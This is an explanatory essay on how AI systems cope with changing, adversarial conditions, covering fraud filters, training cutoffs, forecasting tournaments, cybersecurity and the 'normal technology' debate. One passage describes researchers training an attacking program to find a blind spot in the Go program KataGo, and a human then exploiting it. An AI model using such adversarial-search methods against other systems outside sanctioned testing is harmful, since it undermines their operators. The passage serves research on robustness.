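A person can often adjust after a single explanation. An investigator who hears that thieves have begun imitating grocery shoppers' purchases can look for the trick the same day, while a conventional fraud filter may need hundreds of newly labeled examples. Good experts also notice when a case fits nothing they have seen, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. A filter that relies on surface patterns scores a new kind of payment the same way it scores a familiar one. But people are poor at telling their sound intuitions from unsound ones, so an expert who notices a strange case may still be too confident about one that looks ordinary.

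Language models have a further handicap, the training cutoff, which is the date their training data end. A model has no information about later events unless an outside source provides it.

Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. Suppose each disguise a thief might use has a 5% chance of fooling any given clerk, and a bank has 1,000 clerks who judge independently. Each disguise then fools about 50 of them. If 1,000 copies of one model do the job instead, each disguise fools either all of them or none. The average number fooled per disguise is still 50, but a thief who tries 60 different disguises has a 95% chance of finding one that fools every copy.

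### Why a model might lose less

Shared software also speeds up the repair. The bank can correct the model once and send the update to every copy, whereas each clerk has to learn the correction and remember to apply it.

Human expertise takes a long time to replace. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that becoming a chess master takes 10,000 hours, and the fire commanders Klein studied had built their knowledge over more than ten years. If a tenth of such knowledge went out of date every year, ten years of practice would leave 6.5 years' worth of current knowledge, and no career could bring the total above ten. This is the worst case, because an experienced commander can learn about a new building material from a bulletin without starting again.

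A model's operator can also test it repeatedly on past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how start-ups give their forecasting programs snapshots of old data, see how different instructions would have changed the forecasts, and repeat this as often as they like. Human forecasters can't redo their forecasts this way because they remember the outcomes.

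### Three ways to update a model

An operator can update a language model by changing its context, the text it receives with each request. The operator can also train the model further or add retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and puts them into the context.

| Method | What the operator changes | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions or facts in the request | At once | The effect ends when the text is gone |
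| Retrieval | A searchable store or news feed | When new documents enter it | The search may miss the document that matters |
| Further training | The model's internal settings | After training and testing | It needs examples and can damage older skills |

The damage in the last row is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material adjusts the same internal settings that hold older skills, so developers usually mix in old examples and test the model again. Continual learning aims to let a model keep improving from use without this loss. It is practical for some small models, such as the linear one that Dasari updated after every labelled case. A large language model does thousands of jobs, and an update that helps with one may harm another without anyone noticing.

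Language models sold in 2026 still have training cutoffs. Wang lists one for each of the six models in his trading benchmark, from December 2023 for Llama 3.2 to June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a January 2025 cutoff but traded in a simulated market that ran to November 2026, so its built-in knowledge was 22 months old by the end. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, but generally by saving notes and adding them to later requests, which is a form of retrieval.

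Retrieving current information can make up for much of what an older model doesn't know. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed a tournament for forecasting bots run by the platform Metaculus from January to April 2026. Metaculus entered 65 bots, built on different language models but given essentially the same instructions. A bot built on o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, came fourth among them, ahead of one version of the much newer GPT-5.2. The differences are well within the margin of error, so the result shows only that an older model could keep up. All of the top 12 bots received summaries of current news, so the ranking can't show how much worse they would have done without them.

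New facts don't amount to a new skill, however. Wang's agents received fresh headlines and still showed no sign of skill at picking shares.

### Flu, the pandemic and Go

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated from web searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Official counts came from doctors' reports and arrived one to two weeks late. The system underestimated the unusual spring wave of swine flu in 2009, so Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about twice the official figure. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later compared the system with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's level will equal the latest official count. Over about eight years, the rule's average error was roughly half that of Google's system.

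The rule in effect uses only one observation, so it has no older data that could go stale. It will always be late when an epidemic changes direction, and it works only while doctors keep reporting. The comparison shows that fresh evidence can be more useful than a large stock of older data. It doesn't show that people adapt better than AI, because it compared a complicated model with a simple one.

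Covid-19 allowed a more direct comparison. Nikos Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts for Germany and Poland in the winter of 2020–21 from a small group of experts and volunteers, and compared them with the combined forecast of several research teams' models. The people's error was about a tenth lower than the models' for cases two weeks ahead, but about a quarter higher for deaths. One explanation is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can learn, while the number of cases depends on how people and governments react to the news. Most of the models were epidemiological, and researchers could adjust them from week to week, so human judgement contributed to both sets of forecasts.

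The clearest case of a shared weakness comes from Go, a board game whose rules haven't changed. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human. Researchers trained an attacking program to look only for KataGo's mistakes, and it found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a loop, missing a danger that a skilled human opponent would have seen. In early 2023, a strong amateur who had studied this weakness won, without a computer's help during play, 14 of 15 games against a top program.

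KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. Researchers then trained new attackers that still beat the improved versions most of the time. The correction reached every updated copy, as the optimistic case assumes, but it protected against the known attack better than it fixed the underlying weakness. Go is also unusually easy to attack, because an attacker can play millions of practice games at no risk, which is more tries than a thief gets.

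Memory can make a model look better prepared for change than it is. Wang tested for this by giving GPT-5.6 Luna the name of a company and a 20-day period in 2022, with no other data, and asking how the share price had moved. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

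The fall from 0.69 to 0.25 mostly reflects a loss of memory rather than forecasting skill, since a model can't remember outcomes that hadn't happened when it was trained. The other models varied, with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2022 and only 0.06 for Llama 3.2. Memory also didn't help much in practice. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast the next 20 days from market data, adding the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. But a start-up that uses past data to test and improve its program can't count on that, because a model may remember some outcomes and use them. The safest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

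### Forecasting as a live test

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that forecasting is unlike chess, where computers have a decisive advantage because they can calculate so much. They think that trained teams already extract almost all the information in the available evidence and that the remaining error is irreducible.

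The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human evolution never selected for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability grows with better polls, training and tools, some of which may come from AI, and so isn't fixed by biology.

Metaculus runs the strictest comparison. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, which couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions, and compared the two teams. For a yes-or-no question, with p as the probability that each team gave to what actually happened, the comparison amounts to:

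score = 100 · ln(p_bots / p_people)

If the people gave the true outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots' score would be about −20. These are the averages that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives for six seasons:

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
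| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots could have been slightly better or noticeably worse. The fall from 20 points to about one is still too large to dismiss, though part of it may be explained by the questions changing every season. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027, and that date no longer looks too early.

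The prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched the professional team but not beaten it. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies parity if both sides are close to the irreducible error. If the bots moved well ahead and stayed there, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But the tournament isn't purely a test of geopolitics, because its questions range from elections to car deliveries. The prediction also becomes very hard to refute if the human side is allowed to use ever better AI.

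A second comparison, ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to account for the time since, a method it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving AI with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound because people who forecast in 2024 had no chance to show how they would have adapted since. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

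Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 entries had done worse than that price by August. No entry, including the superforecasters', had reliably beaten it. An AI may therefore need to do little more than stay close to the price to match people on these questions.

### What the Metaculus Cup measured

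On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Bots also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that building it took him less than 150 hours and cost a couple of thousand dollars.

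According to Hindustan Times, the forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. This scoring rewards constant updating as well as judgement. A bot can check the news on every question every day for four months, which most people with jobs don't have time to do. Frequent updating is an advantage in a changing environment, but it differs from making a better forecast with the same information at the same moment. The Metaculus team comparison removes much of this advantage by scoring each forecast at a single point in time.

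The opposition was also weaker, because anyone can enter the Cup. In Metaculus's summer comparison with professionals, people took the top four individual places, although the number of professionals in the top ten had fallen from nine to six in one season. A high rank in a large field can also be misleading. *AI forecasting in 2026*, from Metaculus, reports that one of its simpler bots came 33rd in the spring Cup among 1,130 people, or in the top 3%. But only 54 people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the lower half. If the summer field was similar, Liang's bot had only a few dozen rivals who answered that consistently. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches.

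The Cup also leaves out forecasts over several years and conditional questions, such as what thieves would do if a bank introduced a new control. Both matter when conditions change. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still have an edge over several years, though nobody has had time to check. A good result on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill at conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still expected it to trail the best superforecasters in November 2026.

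### When people and models do better together

Averaging forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes. If n forecasters are equally good, each with error variance σ², and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten forecasters removes 72% of the error variance if the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.2, but only 18% if ρ = 0.8, and at that level adding more forecasters hardly helps. Ten bots that use similar language models and read the same news are probably closer to the higher correlation, so one person who thinks differently could add more than an eleventh bot. Weak members can also lower a team's score. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.3.

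AI and human forecasters seem to make different mistakes. In spring, the bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but led by 3.5 points on numerical ones, though with only 21 continuous numerical questions this lead could be chance. Good forecasters already divide the work with AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week, and mentions a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People can call someone, visit a place, or notice an odd loophole in a question.

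Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The team did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, perhaps because they could tell when to ignore it. Kahneman and Klein warn of automation bias, in which supervisors grow passive because the machine is usually right. Passive supervisors are the least likely to notice that conditions have changed.

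Even an attentive team can go wrong if it keeps its old weights for AI and human forecasts after conditions change. Suppose a model's forecasts of next week's fraud losses are typically off by 10% and an investigator's by 20%, with independent errors. The best weighted average gives the model 80% of the weight and has a typical error of 8.9%. Then thieves change their methods, and the model's typical error rises to 30% while the investigator's stays the same. With the old weights, the team's typical error is 24%, worse than the investigator's 20%. Cutting the model's weight to 31% would reduce the error to 17%, lower than either forecaster's alone, but the team first has to find out that the model has become less accurate.

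## Judging whether the speed limit is permanent

When thieves change their methods, a bank's model and its human investigators wait for the same evidence about what changed. An AI that matches the investigators can therefore still face a speed limit. Whether the limit is permanent depends on what changing conditions do to a deployed system:

- They may delay its first deployment, if a bank won't launch a filter that could be out of date by the time managers approve it.
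- They may impose a running cost, because staff have to keep collecting labels and retraining.
- They may cap its performance, so that the filter misses some fraud however much the bank spends.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Self-driving cars took two decades to reach the public, but much of what their makers learned about braking and cyclists will stay useful. Fraud filters have always needed fresh data, and banks use them anyway. A trading firm may be able to launch a strategy in a day and easily afford its upkeep, but competitors still hold down its profits.

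### The share of time a system is out of date

Suppose conditions change at regular intervals, and the operator needs some time after each change to bring the system back to full performance. Then:

out-of-date share = recovery time / time between changes

If recovery takes longer than the interval, the share is 100%. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical filter that catches 90% of fraud when it is current and 72% when it is out of date.

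| Time between changes | Recovery time | Out-of-date share | Average fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 67% | 78% |
| 30 days | 2 days | 7% | 89% |
| 3 days | 2 days | 67% | 78% |

Recovering ten times faster helps a great deal until opponents also become ten times faster. The bank is then back at 67%, but it has to recover about 122 times a year instead of 12, so its running cost rises tenfold unless each recovery becomes cheaper.

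This formula suits changes that come from outside, such as a pandemic. Thieves often change their method because the bank has blocked the old one, so the time between changes depends partly on the bank. If the bank needs R days to block a new method and thieves then need W days to find another:

out-of-date share = R / (R + W)

With R = 20 and W = 10, thieves change methods every 30 days and the share is again 67%. Cutting R to 2 days lowers the share to 17% rather than 7%, because thieves who are blocked sooner also move on sooner. If W then falls to one day, the share returns to 67%. The share depends only on the ratio of R to W, so AI that sped up both sides by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

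### Testing the case for permanence

The case for a permanent speed limit combines three claims. Continuing drift keeps error from falling below some minimum. Outcomes take time to appear, and software can't make a loan default sooner. Opponents also get better tools, so attacks speed up as defences do.

The error floor limits how accurate a system can be, but faster labels or slower drift would lower it. The same floor applies to anyone who has to learn from the same evidence, so it gives a bank no reason to prefer human investigators. A filter that can never catch more than 80% of fraud may still be well worth running.

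The wait for outcomes is harder to remove. Suppose the 20-day recovery consists of 12 days until cardholders complain, four days of investigation, and four days of retraining and approval. If AI cuts the last eight days to one, recovery still takes 13 days. With changes every 30 days, the filter is then out of date 43% of the time. To recover in two days, the bank would also have to shorten the wait for complaints.

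That wait ranges from seconds for a robotaxi to years for some investment scams. In software, a defender often doesn't have to wait for a victim, because they can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the program and get a clear result. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools. These tools feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail. A bank has no comparable way to test whether someone will fall for a romance scam.

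Even if opponents improve too, that doesn't by itself establish a cap. Thieves' experience also goes stale when the bank changes its filter. Their one lasting advantage is that they learn within seconds whether a payment went through. Random checks can make this evidence less reliable, but the bank still has to wait as long as before for its own.

### Testing the case against permanence

Retraining can settle when people respond to a model in a limited and consistent way, but that result doesn't cover an opponent who keeps inventing new methods. Against such an opponent, the hope is that evasion has drawbacks, and the kind of drawback matters. AI can easily generate thousands of disguised versions of a banned message, so nobody has to search by hand for one that gets through. But if a disguise confuses the intended readers, making it easier to produce won't help them understand it.

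General skills could shorten recovery by letting a system learn from fewer examples. According to Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, some people who expect fast progress argue that an AI that becomes extremely good at programming may develop broad abilities that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. If they are right, a system could recognise a new scam from a short description, as an experienced investigator can.

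This would help even if the typical label arrived no sooner, because some victims complain early. Suppose a new scam has 1,000 victims, of whom ten complain within two days and 500 within six weeks. A conventional filter that needs 500 examples can't learn the pattern for six weeks, but a system that needs only ten can respond after two days. The early response is riskier, since the first ten victims may not be typical. And if nobody complains for six weeks, learning from ten examples saves no time.

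The evidence for such general skill is mixed. Recent language models recognised unfamiliar coded wording better than simple classifiers trained on labelled posts. But Wang's trading agents did not reliably profit from fresh news, and KataGo lost to a strategy that few of its earlier opponents would have tried. Skill seems to carry over best when a new tactic resembles something the model has encountered, and opponents have good reason to avoid familiar tactics.

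### Which side AI speeds up more

The clearest recent change is in finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Ahmad (2026), in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, reports that it could find and exploit vulnerabilities at an unprecedented rate, but argues that it doesn't change the rules of cybersecurity.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Anthropic Mythos*, he argues that if AI-designed attacks keep growing exponentially, defenders can't respond just once. Dividing a network into sealed compartments might stop a sudden attack, but spending on defence has to grow as fast as the attacks do. For example, if attacks double every four months and a new measure stops nine out of ten, the number that succeed will return to its original level in about 13 months.

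That conclusion depends on the growth continuing, which Blank assumes, and on a defensive measure stopping the same share of attacks however many there are. But once a particular flaw is closed, a million attempts to use it will fail just as one would. New software brings new flaws, so the work doesn't end, but defenders don't have to deal with every old flaw again. Blank hopes that the next generation of AI defences will create a new equilibrium.

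*Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, by the security firm TrustedSec, describes earlier contests between attackers and defenders. For years, browser plug-ins such as Flash and Java were an easy way into people's computers, until the industry got rid of them. Windows gained protections that made many attacks harder and less reliable. Attackers then turned to functions that businesses couldn't do without, such as scripts and the macros in office documents. Each defence remained useful against the attack it was built for, but defenders also had to deal with the new attacks. TrustedSec sells security services, but this history doesn't depend on its opinion of Mythos.

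AI may weaken some of the older protections. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that many defences make an attack slow and painstaking rather than impossible. AI can do much of that tedious work. The same article says that Mythos is strongest on widely used open-source code, which it has encountered most often, and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it stalled on a simulated industrial network. Defenders who know their own unusual systems could therefore have an advantage over outsiders, but an attacker with the same specialist knowledge could use the model for the rest of the work.

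Narayanan and Kapoor expect better tools to favour defenders in many cases, because defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), notes that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A bank has to approve a new tool, connect it to old software and train its staff, which lengthens R, while a gang can try the tool the same day, which shortens W. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could therefore help attackers more than defenders for a while, even if the technology favours defence.

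Small organisations will probably be the slowest to recover. Blank expects that improvements at the best-defended companies won't spread, and that many others will lack important fixes for years. Suppose a software maker repairs each flaw in two days, but a small hospital takes 90 days to install the repair. If attackers find a new flaw every 30 days, the software maker looks up to date 93% of the time, while the hospital is always missing at least one repair.

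According to the 2026 essay, testing powerful models before release could give defenders a head start. With 60 days' notice, the hospital would be exposed to each flaw for 30 days instead of 90. The essay also says that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months, so a head start shorter than the time organisations need to install repairs would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it.

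The fraud figures are no more decisive. UK Finance doesn't separate frauds that used AI from the rest, and Stripe's claim about card testing covers only one side of the contest. Annual losses aren't enough to determine R or W anyway, because they also depend on how many people shop online and how much each victim has to lose.

To measure the two speeds, banks could record three dates for every new method: when criminals first used it, when a control began to stop it, and when its replacement appeared. Trade bodies that already pool intelligence could combine these records. If W fell faster than R from one year to the next, AI or something else would be helping criminals more than banks. Until such records exist, the evidence supports the claim that attackers' capabilities in software have made a worrying jump, but not that attack is gaining on defence in general.

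### Spam and fraud filters spread anyway

Constant opposition has not always kept AI out of a field. In the early 1990s HNC Software, which FICO later bought, began selling Falcon, a system that used a neural network to score card payments for fraud. In 1998, researchers from Stanford and Microsoft described a spam filter that learned from labelled mail, and such filters became common in the following decade. Thieves and spammers tried to defeat these systems from the start, yet card payments and email were among the first areas where ordinary people encountered machine learning.

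Spammers' attempts to evade filters may even have encouraged companies to adopt filters that learn. The alternative was a list of hand-written rules, which also went out of date. When spammers changed their wording, a company could retrain a filter on last week's mail sooner than its staff could rewrite hundreds of rules. The fact that a model goes stale is a reason to avoid it only if the alternative goes stale more slowly.

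Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting reoffending or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Adoption of newer methods was slow even though few of the people affected were probing the models day after day, as spammers probe a filter. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal.

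Most errors in spam and fraud detection are also unusually easy for people to correct. A reader can delete an unwanted message or retrieve a genuine one from the spam folder, and a customer can call the bank about a refused payment. Suppose an out-of-date system makes ten extra errors a day and takes 20 days to recover, so each change causes 200 extra errors. If an error costs £132, the average loss in a British remote-purchase fraud in 2025, the total is £26,400. If each error is an injury that costs £1 million, the total is £200 million, although the out-of-date share is the same.

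This reply limits what the history can prove, but even if it is right, change alone doesn't cause the delay, because a field where errors do little harm can adopt AI quickly while opponents constantly adapt. The delay comes from change combined with errors that do serious harm or can't be undone, since the operator has to show again that the system is safe after each change. Some errors in fraud detection are serious too. A bank may be unable to recover the savings that a customer sent to a fake investment firm, yet banks use models against such scams, with staff and warnings as further protection.

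The history is better evidence of adoption than of performance. Filters became useful early and their owners have paid to maintain them ever since, which suggests that the cost was bearable. But fraud losses remain high, so the filters haven't eliminated the problem they were built for. Two successful fields also don't show how many others companies tried and abandoned.

### What the two camps disagree about

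The wider dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that write and edit whole files of code on their own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design can't remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

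Scott Alexander responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. He notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He thinks poor data efficiency is probably why self-driving cars needed two decades, meaning that they learned too little from each hour on the road. He sees no reason why future systems should be less efficient than people, or why human efficiency should be the limit. A system that learned from ten complaints instead of 500, for example, could recover faster.

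But data efficiency does little to shorten the part of the delay spent proving that a car drives safely. To be 95% confident that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its operator needs about 300 million miles without a death. A car that learned to drive in ten hours would need just as many, unless its maker found another way to demonstrate its safety. A fleet that covers 5 million miles a week would take 60 weeks. A larger fleet would be quicker, but regulators would have to allow it onto the roads before its safety had been demonstrated.

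Alexander also mentions the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day, and asks how efficient a model would have to be to learn from them. The main obstacle may be missing or misleading feedback rather than too little data. A conversation records the advice a user received but often not whether it worked, and a user who has just sent money to a fraudster may describe the investment as a success.

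He argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Many doctors, for example, consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy an approved tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That is a fair point about what AI could eventually do, but a bank's slowness is part of the time it takes its filter to recover. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same case for the whole economy, where even rapidly improving models have to get past courts, regulators and old computer systems. In a contest with criminals, the criminals may also be the boldest users of AI.

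Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and handle new situations at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and entered use within a decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it requires a feedback loop with the real world that would limit the pace. The other three expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

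That disagreement is about how soon anyone can build such a system, and it leaves open whether the finished system would stay current. By definition, strong AGI would adapt to a new fraud at least as well as the best investigator. But even the best investigator has to wait until some sign of the fraud appears, so even the forecast in *AI 2027* is compatible with a lasting speed limit in the slowest domains.

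Other writers think the bottleneck is in the models themselves. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools from language models for his own work. He concluded that large companies haven't used them to transform their work because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers are stodgy. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical about many of these obstacles.

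*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes two possibilities. Either models will soon learn on the job, which would make much of the special training companies now give them pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expected gradual progress, so he didn't think the first company to make some headway would pull far ahead of the others. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats continual learning as one of six missing abilities and lists data efficiency separately.

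Continual learning would let a bank update its model without waiting for the next retraining, and data efficiency would let it act on the first few complaints. Neither would reveal a fraud that no customer, investigator or other bank had yet noticed. If the first sign of a new scam took six weeks to appear, a model that updated every night would still be learning from older scams during those six weeks.
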